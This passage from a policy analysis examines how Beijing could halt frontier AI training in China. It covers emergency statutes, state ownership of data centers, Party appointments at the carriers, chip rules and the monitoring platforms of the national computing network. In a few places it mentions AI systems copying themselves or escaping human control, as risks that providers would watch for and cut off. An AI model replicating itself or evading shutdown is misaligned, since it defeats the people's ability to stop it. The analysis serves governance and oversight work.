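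Article 2 of the measures excludes companies and research bodies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore run its most dangerous experiments on an internal model for months without the measures applying, and the suspension power would become relevant only when the model was released.

Rules on human-like interaction services took effect in mid-July 2026, according to a weekly bulletin from the national research center for industrial control security. These services are chatbots that imitate a personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. The draft that CAC published for comment in December 2025 had the same escalating sanctions, from a warning to suspension of the service by the competent departments. A rule about companion chatbots is unlikely to contain a power over data centers.

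Officials use their authority over services on a large scale. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI applications, CAC dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. "Dealt with" may mean anything from correction to removal. The campaign shows that CAC can find and pressure many application companies at once, but finding a training cluster takes different skills.

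Texts that discuss loss of control and dangerous capabilities are mostly voluntary. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, written by the standards committee TC260, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. TC260 also issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025. The guidelines divide incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated monitoring of model inputs and outputs. TC260's secretariat describes the series they belong to as technical guidance documents, and a company that ignores them breaks no law. An official could still cite them to argue that an operator failed to take the "necessary measures" that a binding statute requires.

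Some companies have promised more than the regulations require. Zhang and colleagues report that MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, promising that in extreme cases they would stop developing a model if they could not reduce its risks. None of the three has published the safety framework it promised.

### Planning for an AI emergency

China's emergency system already includes AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Emergency Response Law applies the same four phases to every kind of disaster: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. A national emergency plan from February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. In April 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, Xi Jinping called for systems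 of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI.

The paper proposes that developers adopt frontier safety policies, which are written commitments that specify which dangerous capabilities a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Regulators would require such a policy, along with tests for catastrophic risks, before registering a model. Developers would share information on threats and have a dedicated channel to the authorities. During an emergency, a developer would restrict access to its model, while computing providers would watch for AI systems copying themselves and cut off the hardware those systems need.

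Most of this would happen before an emergency, which is sensible because companies wouldn't have to choose their stopping points in a crisis. But the proposal leaves the cutoff to the computing providers and does not specify which official could order a reluctant provider to act. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, goes further and recommends an emergency authority to order interruptions at the infrastructure level. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments from several jurisdictions, including China, and found binding requirements to stop in only seven.

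Eighteen months after Xi's remarks, Beijing does not appear to have published a dedicated AI emergency plan. In May 2026, the national computer emergency team announced a preventive program to test AI cybersecurity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026). In June, the State Council released its plan for modernizing the emergency system by 2030. Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* describes a program of workplace safety and disaster relief and does not mention AI incidents. Securities Times reported that the plan does call for more AI computing, but as a tool for emergency services.

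In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a platform to supervise AI safety and warn of risks. The six dangers he named, listed in 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026), include political disinformation, cyberattacks and leaks of secrets, but not an AI system escaping human control. On 9 October the Party leadership and the State Council again listed building a monitoring, warning and response system as a task, in nearly the same words Xi had used, National Business Daily reported. An unpublished plan may exist, but the repetition suggests that the work is unfinished.

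### Whether the missing clause would slow a first halt

One view is that China does not need a special power to order a halt. The Emergency Response Law already lets a government ban the use of equipment, and the State Council can take charge of anything that crosses provincial borders. Operators also have reasons to obey that have little to do with statutes, because they depend on telecom licences and official goodwill. A court challenge would come too late to prevent a halt.

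The reaction to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, supports this view. In February, the industry ministry issued a security warning through one of its databases. In March, according to Zhang and colleagues, the national computer emergency team added its own warning, and central regulators moved to restrict the software at state-owned companies and government agencies. They did this without a law on AI agents. However, restricting what state bodies install is much easier than stopping a private company's most valuable project.

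The opposing view rests on experience with COVID-19. Cao Yanlin, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, recalls that local officials were at first unsure whether to apply the Emergency Response Law or the law on infectious diseases. Later they mostly used the latter. The 2024 revision settled that question. When the State Council's representative presented the revision to legislators in 2021, he listed other defects in the old law, including reporting rules that made information slower and less accurate and a command structure that no longer fitted the government's organization. An AI emergency could raise similar doubt, because CAC, MIIT, the police and the emergency ministry could each cite a different statute.

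China took drastic action in the pandemic despite doubts about the statutes. Wuhan's health authorities announced the first cluster of cases on 31 December 2019, and the city was under lockdown on 23 January. Much of the delay probably came from what officials knew and were willing to report. A prepared AI plan could shorten that part of the delay by defining the warning signs that oblige a developer to call the government, naming the official who takes the call, and deciding in advance which sites to stop first. General emergency law leaves all three open. It also lacks rules on preserving evidence from a stopped system or testing it before a restart, gaps that Perez finds in AI instruments generally.

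The lack of a specific clause would probably cause little delay once the top leadership had decided on a halt. Before then, it could cause days or weeks of delay while officials worked out whether the situation was an emergency and which authority was responsible for it. The gap matters most for a halt meant to prevent harm, because Article 73 is easiest to use after damage has occurred.

A national AI law could specify what would trigger a halt and who would decide on it. In July 2026 the planning ministry called for faster work on such a law, according to Merits & Tree. The government's other priorities weigh against a broad power to order halts. Xinhua reported that the State Council, at its 29 June meeting, called for a tiered system of AI safety supervision and for faster construction of very large computing clusters.

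## Ownership records of China's data-center operators

Emergency statutes cover any data center in mainland China, but officials have to pick the right clause and then rely on the operator to comply. Where the state owns the operator, the government can instead instruct the company as its shareholder, and the Party, which picks the chairman, can replace one who refuses. How much AI computing Beijing could stop this way depends on who owns the country's data centers. China does not appear to publish a register of owners, so the evidence comes from company filings, market surveys and industry statistics, which count different things.

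### Market shares and what they measure

China's three state carriers, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, together held 99.1% of the country's wired telecom market in 2024, according to *Wired Telecommunications in China Industry Data and Analysis* (Walker, 2025).

The carriers' share of computing is harder to work out. The telecom industry earned 450.8 billion yuan in 2025 from cloud computing, data centers, big data and connected devices, according to the MIIT figures in GMT Eight's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2026). That was about a quarter of the industry's total revenue, which Caixin Global's *China's telecom industry stalls as traditional revenue dries up* (2026) puts at 1.75 trillion yuan. The carriers probably earned nearly all of the 450.8 billion yuan, but the category includes mobile connections for devices such as electricity meters as well as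 data centers full of AI chips, so it is a poor guide to their share of computing.

Private companies lead the cloud market. Customers in mainland China spent $14.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, according to the research firm Omdia's *Mainland China Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rises 26% in Q4 2025* (2026). Alibaba had 37% of that, Huawei 17% and Tencent about 10%. Other providers, including Baidu, ByteDance and the carriers' own clouds, shared the rest. Omdia counts computing that outside providers host and sell over the internet, so its figures omit colocation and clusters that companies run for themselves.

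Other surveys also put Alibaba at about a third. It had 32.8% of the market for rented servers and storage in 2025, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to Gartner figures reported by China Innovation Watch. For AI cloud services alone, GMT Eight's *Alibaba widens lead in China's AI cloud* (2025) gives it roughly 36%, ahead of ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu. Baidu had been level with Alibaba in one part of that market a year earlier, so the rankings can change quickly. All of these are mainly shares of sales, so they don't distinguish a bank that rents databases from a start-up that spends the same amount on training a model.

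The independent operators, which mostly rent space to other companies, are much smaller. GDS had revenue of 11.43 billion yuan in 2025, according to iTiger's *GDS-SW Reports 10.8% Rise in 2025 Net Revenue to RMB 11.43 Billion*. VNET, called 21Vianet until 2021, had 9.95 billion. It ended the year with 889 MW of wholesale capacity in service, according to Quartr's *VNET Group (VNET) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). That is under 3% of the 32 GW that Rystad Energy counts nationwide.

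Local governments own AI centers, but the number is unknown. More than 30 cities were building or planning one by March 2023, according to *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a brief from the Berlin institute MERICS. Private firms such as Alibaba and SenseTime led many of these projects, although the state-owned China Telecom was also active. A city can therefore pay for a center that a private company designs and operates.

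Lists of individual sites are too incomplete to fill the gaps. Baxtel's *China Data Center Market*, a commercial directory, lists 303 facilities totaling 5,363 megawatts, about a sixth of Rystad's total, and some of them are in Hong Kong. It lists only 23 China Telecom sites, surely a large undercount for a carrier that operates in every province. There also appears to be no public list of who owns the 52 centers with more than 10,000 AI chips each.

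### Landlords and tenants

The company that sells a cloud service often doesn't own the building. S&P Global Ratings' *China Data Centers* (2025) says Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei look for large independent landlords that can deliver space quickly and run it reliably. GDS Holdings reported that cloud companies accounted for 55.1% of the area its customers had committed to at the end of 2024, and internet companies for another 31.8%. An AI start-up could train a model on Alibaba's servers in a GDS building connected by a state carrier's fibre. Omdia would count the revenue as Alibaba's, even though GDS would control the building's power.

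State companies also rent data-center space to technology firms. Ma (2026) suggests in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* that big Chinese technology companies rely as much on state-backed data centers as on their own. He offers this as one possible reason why the largest American companies outspend their Chinese counterparts on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. This is conjecture, but there are examples of technology firms using state-backed infrastructure. According to MERICS, Peng Cheng Lab, which the governments of Guangdong and Shenzhen set up in 2018, supplied infrastructure that helped Huawei develop its PanGu language models.

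If Ma is right, a halt order to state-owned landlords could affect a large part of the private companies' computing. But none of these records show how much AI training happens in state-owned data halls. A carrier knows how many racks it has leased out and how much power they draw. If the tenant brought its own servers, only the tenant knows for certain whether they are training a model or serving video.

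The state's share will probably grow. The NDRC has drafted a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centers, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Constantin (2026), *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*. China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of it. Whether planners could schedule or stop work on the network depends on its software, not on who owns it.

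These figures cover only computing inside China. Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research estimates in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* that data centers abroad supply roughly 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese firms. Chinese data-center landlords cannot shut off that computing.

### How the Party directs a state company

| Operator | Who owns it | The state's position as an owner |
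|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, China Mobile, China Unicom | The central government, through parent groups with listed subsidiaries | The Party appoints the top managers |
| City AI centers | Often a local state investment company | City leaders control the owner, but a private partner may run the machines |
| VNET | Its founder, stock-market investors and a Shandong state company that bought in at the end of 2023 | A large minority stake |
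| GDS | Its founder, who has extra votes, and stock-market investors | No controlling stake |
| Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance | Founders, staff and investors | At most small stakes, mainly in media subsidiaries |
| Huawei | Its employees, through a trade-union body | None that Huawei acknowledges |

The state-asset commission is formally the carriers' shareholder, but the Party's Central Organization Department, which manages senior appointments across the government, selects their chairmen and general managers. The chairman normally also serves as the company's Party secretary. In August 2015, for example, the Party swapped the chairmen of two competitors, moving Wang Xiaochu from China Telecom to China Unicom and Chang Xiaobing from China Unicom to China Telecom. At the same time, Shang Bing, a vice-minister at MIIT, took over at China Mobile. Executives whose careers depend on the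 Party in this way have little reason to put a customer's contract ahead of an instruction from its leadership.

Under Article 170 of the Company Law, the Party organization in a state-funded company also "plays a leading role" and discusses major business matters. In practice, the Party committee considers these matters before the board does, and several people usually sit on both. If Beijing wanted a carrier to close its AI halls, the committee could agree and pass the order to the provincial subsidiaries without waiting for a shareholders' vote or for MIIT to open a case.

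The order would then have to pass from headquarters to a provincial company, a city branch and a hall manager. Managers at each level would know that the Party could end their careers for disobedience, but also that carriers punish managers for outages. Ownership records don't show whether the hall manager would switch off a customer's servers within the hour or first ask for written confirmation. This should still be faster than a licence proceeding, because nobody in the chain has the right to a hearing before acting.

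This route works best at facility (a), the hall that a state carrier runs. It should also work at a city's AI center, although the order would probably go through the city's leaders, and the staff who can stop a particular job may work for a private partner. At facility (b), it works only if the landlord is a state company.

### Party committees and 1% stakes in private firms

Private companies have Party organizations as well. Article 18 of the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for Party activities, and any workplace with at least three full Party members is supposed to have a branch. Under the Party constitution, branches in private firms guide and supervise compliance with the law but have no authority over business decisions. A private company's Party committee is useful to Beijing mainly as a channel to senior managers, some of whom belong to it.

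Special management shares, often called golden shares, carry stronger rights. A state investor buys about 1% of a subsidiary, and the company's articles give it powers that an ordinary 1% shareholder would not have. Weibo, a social-media company, has disclosed the terms of one such deal. In 2020 a firm linked to the China Internet Investment Fund, a state fund that CAC helped set up, took 1% of the subsidiary that holds Weibo's main licences. The firm appoints one of the subsidiary's three directors, who can veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising. In 2021 ByteDance sold 1% of a Beijing subsidiary to a similar investor and gave it one of the three board seats. In 2023 an affiliate of the China Internet Investment Fund took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou.

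The state's known stakes are mostly in subsidiaries that run news, video or social media, and none appears to be in the part of a company that operates the cloud. A veto over content would not let a state-appointed director order engineers to shut down a cluster, and a director with one vote in three cannot pass a resolution alone. But the director could hear about the company's AI plans early and deliver a warning from Beijing to the people in charge. Fear of punishment would probably be what persuades them, as several technology companies were punished between 2020 and 2022.

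Some state investors hold much more than 1%. Shandong Hi-Speed, a group owned by Shandong province and best known for its toll roads, paid $299 million for about 42% of VNET through a Hong Kong-listed subsidiary at the end of 2023. A holding of that size usually brings board seats and a say in choosing managers. But Beijing would have to go through Shandong's leaders to use the votes, and they would be voting to damage their own investment.

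GDS is harder to influence through its shares. It is a Cayman Islands company listed in New York and Hong Kong, and GDS Holdings' *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* describes it as controlled through weighted voting rights, which let its founder, William Huang, outvote investors with more shares on some questions. Its contracts also give it reason to be cautious about cutting a customer's power. GDS warns investors that customers could sue for lost profits after an interruption, and that it has no liability insurance. S&P adds that landlords usually face large financial penalties if they break their service commitments to the big technology companies. A GDS manager would therefore want something in writing from the authorities first, as a defence if the customer sued.

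Share ownership gives Beijing the least control over facility (c), the self-use data center. Its owner is usually a private company, and any golden share is likely to be held in a different subsidiary from the one that runs the machines.

### State control of the lines

Even private data centers depend on the state carriers for their connections. Operators such as GDS and VNET are "carrier-neutral", meaning their customers can choose among several networks. VNET's *Corporate Profile* describes customers placing their servers in its halls and connecting to China's internet backbone, the long-distance network that links the country's cities. The state carriers own nearly all of that backbone, so a customer who leaves one can only switch to another state company. Beijing could isolate any data center in the country by instructing a handful of companies, whose leaders the Party appoints, to disconnect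 it.

A disconnection would take chatbots offline, stop any training run spread over several sites, and lock out engineers who manage their cluster from another city. It would not necessarily stop a run inside one building. At facility (d), the rented cluster in Johor, the carriers could cut or slow the link from China, but the customer could send engineers to Malaysia or hire some there.

The longest precedent in China is the internet cutoff in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of the country's Uyghurs live. After deadly riots in the regional capital, Ürümqi, on 5 July 2009, the authorities cut internet access, text messaging and international calls across the region. They restored access to a few state-run news sites in late December and to more sites over the following months. Full access returned on 14 May 2010, just over ten months after the riots. The region covers about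 a sixth of China's territory and had more than 20 million people.

The carriers imposed the cutoff within a day or so, almost eight years before the Cybersecurity Law expressly allowed the State Council to restrict networks in a region. They kept it up for ten months, although local businesses lost contact with customers and suppliers elsewhere. This is good evidence that state carriers will obey an expensive order quickly and for a long time.

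The 2009 internet cutoff in Xinjiang is much weaker evidence about AI computing. People in Xinjiang could still open many local websites, so servers inside the region and the lines between them kept working. The authorities wanted to stop people from communicating with the outside and had no reason to stop machines. Xinjiang also had little computing in 2009 that the rest of the country needed. That may change. Ma cites reports that developers will build more data centers there to use its surplus wind and solar power. A similar cutoff would then interrupt services in other provinces, so Beijing would have more reason to keep it short.

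### State funding and the order against foreign chips

The state can also attach conditions to money it has given to companies it doesn't own. In late 2025 officials did this to restrict the chips used in data centers, according to a Reuters report that Free Malaysia Today republished as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Two unnamed people told Reuters that new projects with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

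The condition could affect many data centers. Reuters found in government tenders that AI data-center projects had received more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, and it reported that most data centers in China had received some. The condition also covered private owners. A technology company in a north-western province that had accepted state money for a planned facility with Nvidia chips put the project on hold before breaking ground. The condition could also apply to a self-use data center whose owner had taken a subsidy, even though that owner does not hold a B11 licence.

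Officials had tightened the rules in steps. In August 2025 they told data-center operators to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese makers, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly set to ban foreign-made AI chips from state-funded data centers*. That month MIIT also asked large private firms spending their own money, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to explain why they were ordering Nvidia's H20 chip instead of a Chinese one, according to Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*. Officials gave state-funded projects orders instead of asking them for explanations.

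Reuters' sources could not say which agency had issued the guidance, or whether it applied nationwide or only in some provinces, but at least one company stopped work. Chinese owners may therefore act on an instruction without a published legal basis, which would save time in a halt. But that company's project had not started, whereas a halt order would begin with sites that are already running. Taking chips out of a half-built hall wastes money and delays the opening, but it interrupts no customers or training runs. Officials left projects past the 30% mark, where removal would usually cost more, to be decided case by case.

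It is also unclear how fully state companies complied. In October 2026 a report linked 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which the United States does not allow companies to export to China, to China Telecom, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). The evidence came from a monitoring tool left exposed online. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* describes the chips as being in the carrier's own data centers. Thirty-two chips would fill about four servers, and they may have belonged to a tenant or been in a building the guidance did not cover. If China Telecom bought them, one of its branches was using foreign chips about a year after Beijing told state-funded projects to do without them.

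## Plans and monitoring systems of the national computing network

Beijing knows whom to call at a state carrier because it owns the company, but it needs other sources to learn where the other large AI clusters are and who uses them. Planners have been collecting that information. Since 2022 they have steered new data centers towards chosen regions, and they are now linking existing ones into a national computing network. The network is meant to let officials monitor computing across the country and let users send work to wherever there is spare capacity. If it covered every large AI cluster and could also end jobs, Beijing could carry out a halt from one control room.

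### From eight hubs to a national network

China started East Data West Computing, the program behind the network, because the coast had most of the demand for computing but was short of land and electricity. In February 2022 the NDRC and three other central bodies finished approving eight hubs. Four are in large urban regions: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macau area and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four, Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, have cheap power and space. Under the program, eastern cities keep work that needs an almost instant response, such as guiding driverless vehicles, while western hubs take storage and model training, according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine summarising reports by Bloomberg and its research arm BloombergNEF.

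Planners marked out ten clusters inside the hubs for large new data centers, including Zhangjiakou near Beijing and Gui'an in Guizhou. They wanted at least 65% of the racks in each cluster to be in use, and they capped the share of each site's electricity that could go to cooling and other overhead.

In December 2023 five agencies issued a second policy, which made the hubs the basis of a network. It aimed for the hub regions to take at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025, and for fast connections between them. By then builders had laid 145 trunk cables around the hubs, and data could travel between any two hubs in under 20 milliseconds, an NDRC spokeswoman said at a press conference (黃, 2026, *截至3月底我國智能算力規模188萬P，為去年兩倍*). She added that market forces would play the decisive role in construction.

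A top-level decision in April 2026 made the national computing network one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside those for water, electricity, telecommunications, city pipelines and logistics, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). In October, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council called for it again in joint guidelines, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*.

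Construction has outpaced the government's targets. MIIT's 2023 action plan aimed for 300 EFLOPS of total computing by 2025. AI computing alone reached 1,590 EFLOPS by the end of 2025, and different number formats can explain only part of the gap. Lianhe Zaobao reported in *中国拟有序部署十万卡级智算集群* (2026) that MIIT's new plan for the sector targets 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2030, with clusters of 100,000 chips or more. Beijing's planners encourage and direct construction, but so far they have not limited the total.

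The national plans, helped by cheap electricity, have influenced where data centers are built. More than half of China's data-center projects are now in the north and north-west, and BloombergNEF expects those regions to have up to a third of working capacity by 2030, according to Inc. Russia. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that 20 of the 30 leading private computing companies had a presence in Inner Mongolia by mid-2026. The AI developers DeepSeek and Z.AI are also building there, at a scale of at least a gigawatt. An official who wanted to stop the largest training runs could therefore start with a few provincial governments.

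This advantage may not last. Liu Yunjie, a network scientist at a state-backed laboratory in Nanjing, wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* that AI training across sites 2,000 kilometers apart had reached 98% of the efficiency of a single site. Ginger River Review's account doesn't give the size of the tests, and a small trial would be weak evidence for how a run on 100,000 chips would perform. But if the result holds at scale, the network will help developers spread a single run over several provinces, which would make them dependent on state carriers' cables that Beijing can cut.

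### Published plans, drafts and rumors

Some computing policies attributed to Beijing are only drafts or rumors. The best-known is a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years, which Bloomberg described in *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the NDRC and other agencies were still in early discussions and that details could change. Under the plan, at least 80% of the technology would come from Chinese suppliers, and the money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds.

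The state-run newspaper Global Times repeated the figure in June 2026 but attributed it to Bloomberg. No agency appears to have adopted or confirmed the plan since. The published MIIT plan contains a larger sum, 3.8 trillion yuan by 2030, but that covers all information infrastructure.

The details of central approval for large projects are also unclear. Inc. Russia reports that big data centers must now get approval from the central authorities before construction begins, so that investors don't build speculative or duplicate sites. The report doesn't specify how big a project has to be or which agency decides, and no text of the rule appears to be public. In *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (July 2026), the consultancy Trivium China described rumors of a related measure, in which the NDRC and MIIT had circulated guidance limiting the types of data center that local governments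 may build.

Both reports are plausible. On 16 October Xi Jinping visited Ulanqab, the Inner Mongolian city where several large operators are building, and warned against disorderly expansion. Local governments have also built AI centers that are partly idle. But Beijing wants more computing overall. In May, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centers in three regions to inspect progress on the network, as Trivium China reported in *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). Beijing seems to be restraining badly planned projects rather than computing in general.

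| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it would add to a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Action plan for linking computing resources (May 2025) | Published in full | Common codes for capacity on offer |
| Automated monitoring in 31 provinces (January 2026) | Official notice, reported by state media | Current figures on capacity |
| MIIT's sector plan for 2026–30 | Published | None directly; it adds more clusters |
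| Central approval of large projects | Press reports, no public text | Details of big sites before they open |
| Limits on what local governments build | Rumor | Fewer scattered sites |
| Investment of 2 trillion yuan | Draft, not known to be adopted | More capacity under state carriers |

If central approval works as reported, it would be valuable because it presumably covers private companies too. An AI developer building a cluster only for itself needs no B11 licence, but to start a large site it would have to tell Beijing the site's owner, location and power needs. Approval would give officials little direct power over a site that is already running, though they could delay its expansion.

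### How data centers join the network

MIIT set out the technical design in its *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), an action plan for connecting computing resources. Under the plan, each block of computing capacity gets a standard identifier that records its owner, industry, location, type and specification. The identifiers cover ordinary servers, AI chips, supercomputers and capacity sold as virtual machines. Providers also open a standard interface through which others can look up what capacity they have and whether it is available.

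The next layer consists of platforms that MIIT calls nodes. One national node assigns the identifiers, monitors how the system is running and publishes market information. Regional and industry nodes connect the providers, search the identifiers for suitable capacity, find a network route and match customers with suppliers. By September 2026 MIIT had approved 17 regional nodes, according to Xinhua. The plan's goals were to link the public capacity of the country's leading computing companies by 2026 and nearly all public capacity by 2028.

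"Public" here means capacity offered to outside users, whoever owns it. MIIT's commentary on the plan says the aim is to make such capacity easy to find and use, like water or electricity. The plan does not require companies to connect clusters they keep for their own use.

Suppose a start-up in Shanghai needs 500 AI chips for two weeks. It searches a regional platform, which finds a data center in Anhui with spare chips and forwards the request. The data center runs the job on its own machines, probably through its own scheduler. An official in charge of the platform could remove the data center from the list and reject new requests. The running job would most likely continue until the data center's staff stopped it, because the plan describes no command for ending a job on a provider's machines.

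The plan calls for platforms to have backup systems, emergency plans and drills so that the supply of computing stays stable. Systems that move a job to another site when a data center fails could also let the job continue despite an order that reached only one site.

### What Shanghai asks of a supplier

In March 2026 Shanghai's industry commission and communications administration invited companies to build "industry nodes", with no more than one per industry. Their notice, *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知*, requires the company building a node to have at least 50 million yuan of registered capital. The operator must meet MIIT's licence requirement for nodes and have no serious record of dishonesty in the past three years. MIIT makes the final choice. Each node gets its identifiers through the national node so that its capacity can, in the notice's words, enter the network and the market.

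The Shanghai Data Bureau and the communications administration issued the second notice, *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), in June. It invited applications from suppliers of computing, users of it, and firms that could help build the platform. Suppliers agree to place their resources in the platform's scheduling system, report the type and scale of those resources, and provide stable service to local users, normally for at least a year. The city may reward good performance with favorable policies or money. The notice sets no penalty for staying out and does not require suppliers to stop computing on official orders.

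Shanghai also runs two platforms, one for monitoring and scheduling in the city and one for linking capacity across the Yangtze delta. The notice gives a separate contact number for each. An official who needed a complete list in an emergency might have to combine records from both.

### What the monitoring systems record

Monitoring extends beyond the marketplaces. In January 2026 MIIT told all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China and "key computing companies" to set up automated monitoring of their computing resources by the end of the year. They were to do this in two batches through the existing China Computing Platform, according to the broadcaster CCTV's *工业和信息化部：全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作* (2026). The stated purpose is to match supply and demand better. CCTV's report refers only to data on "computing resources" and doesn't name the key companies or mention users or the jobs they run.

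Registration for the same platform gives a better idea of what officials already know. In January 2025 the city's industry commission gave companies one week to register every computing center with more than 100 standard racks, under its *关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025). A hundred standard racks amount to 250 kilowatts, enough for about 200 H100-class chips, which is far fewer than a serious training cluster has. The notice makes no exception for centers that serve only their owner.

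A few months later the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration ran a wider census. Shanghai's notice on the census covered centers in operation, under construction and still in planning. Companies had to report investment, rack occupancy, the number of AI chips and the share made in China, and were responsible for the accuracy of the figures. Officials could use this data to rank sites by the number of chips and contact their owners. But the census covered the situation only as of 31 March 2025, and companies filled in the forms themselves, so those with smuggled chips had both a reason and an opportunity to leave them out.

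Neither survey appears to have collected customers' names or details of their work, but some local systems do. In November 2025, the city of Xiamen published technical instructions for its scheduling platform, the *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档*. Data centers that connect to the platform report the identity, brand and model of every AI chip. They also report each customer's name and company code, the amount of computing it uses per day, and how much of that runs on Nvidia chips rather than Chinese ones. Every day they send hourly readings of how busy each customer's processors, memory and network are.

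With this data, an official could probably identify a training run without seeing the model. Training tends to keep chips busy day and night, while the load on a chatbot usually falls when its users sleep. The customer's contract is less useful, because centers choose its purpose from 13 categories, such as smart transport, healthcare or tourism, and none of them is AI training. The platform also has no field for the name of a model or an individual job. Xiamen wrote these instructions for its own platform, and other cities or MIIT may collect less.

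The data center sends reports to the platform, which replies only to confirm receipt or return an error. The platform has no message for ordering a data center to stop a job or cut off a customer.

National coverage is hard to judge. In September 2026 MIIT announced that it had achieved coordinated nationwide monitoring of computing power, China Daily reported. The same month Xinhua said that the national service platform was still "steadily connecting" the platforms of the 31 regions. A roadmap that MIIT, the CAC and the NDRC issued on 26 November again calls for establishing a unified national platform to monitor and schedule computing, according to Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks* (2026). Most likely, every province now sends in some data, but detailed coverage and common scheduling are still incomplete.

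### Whether the network works as a switch

Information may be what a halt needs most, which is the argument for taking the network seriously. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put finding the chips before inspecting them or shutting them off, and China has made more progress on finding them than on any means of controlling them remotely. It has a register with a low threshold, a census that counted chips, and a monitoring system that covered 1,129 facilities at the end of 2025. Once officials know a site's address and owner, they can use their existing powers. They could send the same list of sites to the carriers, the grid companies and the provincial governments, and inspectors could start with the biggest clusters. Without such a list, officials would spend the first days of a halt finding out what exists.

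The platform would not need to end jobs itself, because operators in mainland China have strong reasons to obey a direct order from Beijing. With data like Xiamen's, officials could also name one customer in the order rather than ask a city to close every data center.

The counterargument is that most of the platforms are marketplaces and that joining them is largely a commercial choice. The national platform had attracted more than 10,000 business users and just over 200 service providers by September 2026, according to Xinhua. It listed about 2,000 products, but that count doesn't show how many of the country's AI chips those products use. *算力经济发展研究报告* (2025), by the industry ministry's research institute CAICT, described the computing economy as still at an early stage, with central policy incomplete.

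The biggest private clusters are the most likely to be missing from the network, because a developer that needs all its chips for its own models has no computing power to sell on a platform. Bloomberg's sources said the 2 trillion yuan excluded spending by companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and that it was unclear how the state network would work with their data centers.

The evidence supports the first argument about finding sites and the second about stopping them. Scheduling means assigning a willing customer's job to a willing provider's machines. To stop private machines, the state would need a connection to each company's control software and a rule requiring the company to accept commands through it. The published plans and local notices contain neither. The November roadmap could lead to stronger powers, since its platform would schedule as well as monitor, but Global Times does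 not explain how the platform would work or whether private clusters would have to join.

A single control system is most likely at facility (a), the state carrier's hall. If Beijing adopts the draft investment plan and the carriers run most of the new sites on shared software, the carriers could eventually pause many halls from headquarters. At facility (b), the rented cloud or colocation site, monitoring can show a cloud customer's use if the local platform collects that data. Monitoring shows less in colocation, where the customer owns the servers. Facility (c), the self-use data center, should appear in the register if its owner has reported honestly. Officials would then know its address and size, but would probably have no data on what it is running.

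These records don't include facility (d), the rented cluster in Johor, because the monitoring covers only mainland China. Offshore capacity may grow with official support. The November roadmap calls for more overseas data centers and cloud infrastructure, according to *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026), an article on the news site bdnews24.

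## Contracts between foreign cloud providers and their Chinese partners

Amazon, Microsoft and Apple offer cloud services in mainland China, but Chinese companies operate them. Beijing would therefore rarely have to send a halt order to the foreign companies, which might seem the most likely to resist one. The contracts establish who has the legal right to cut off a customer, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly anyone would do it.

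### Why foreign clouds need a partner

Selling cloud services requires a B11 licence, and before 2024 a company with any foreign shareholder generally couldn't get one. Morrison Foerster's *China Pilots Relaxed Foreign Ownership Limits for Data Center* lists two exceptions. Qualified investors from Hong Kong or Macau could own up to 50% of a licence holder. Foreign-owned companies in Hainan, an island province, could serve customers there or abroad from facilities on the island. In many other value-added telecom services, foreign investors could own up to 50% of a company.

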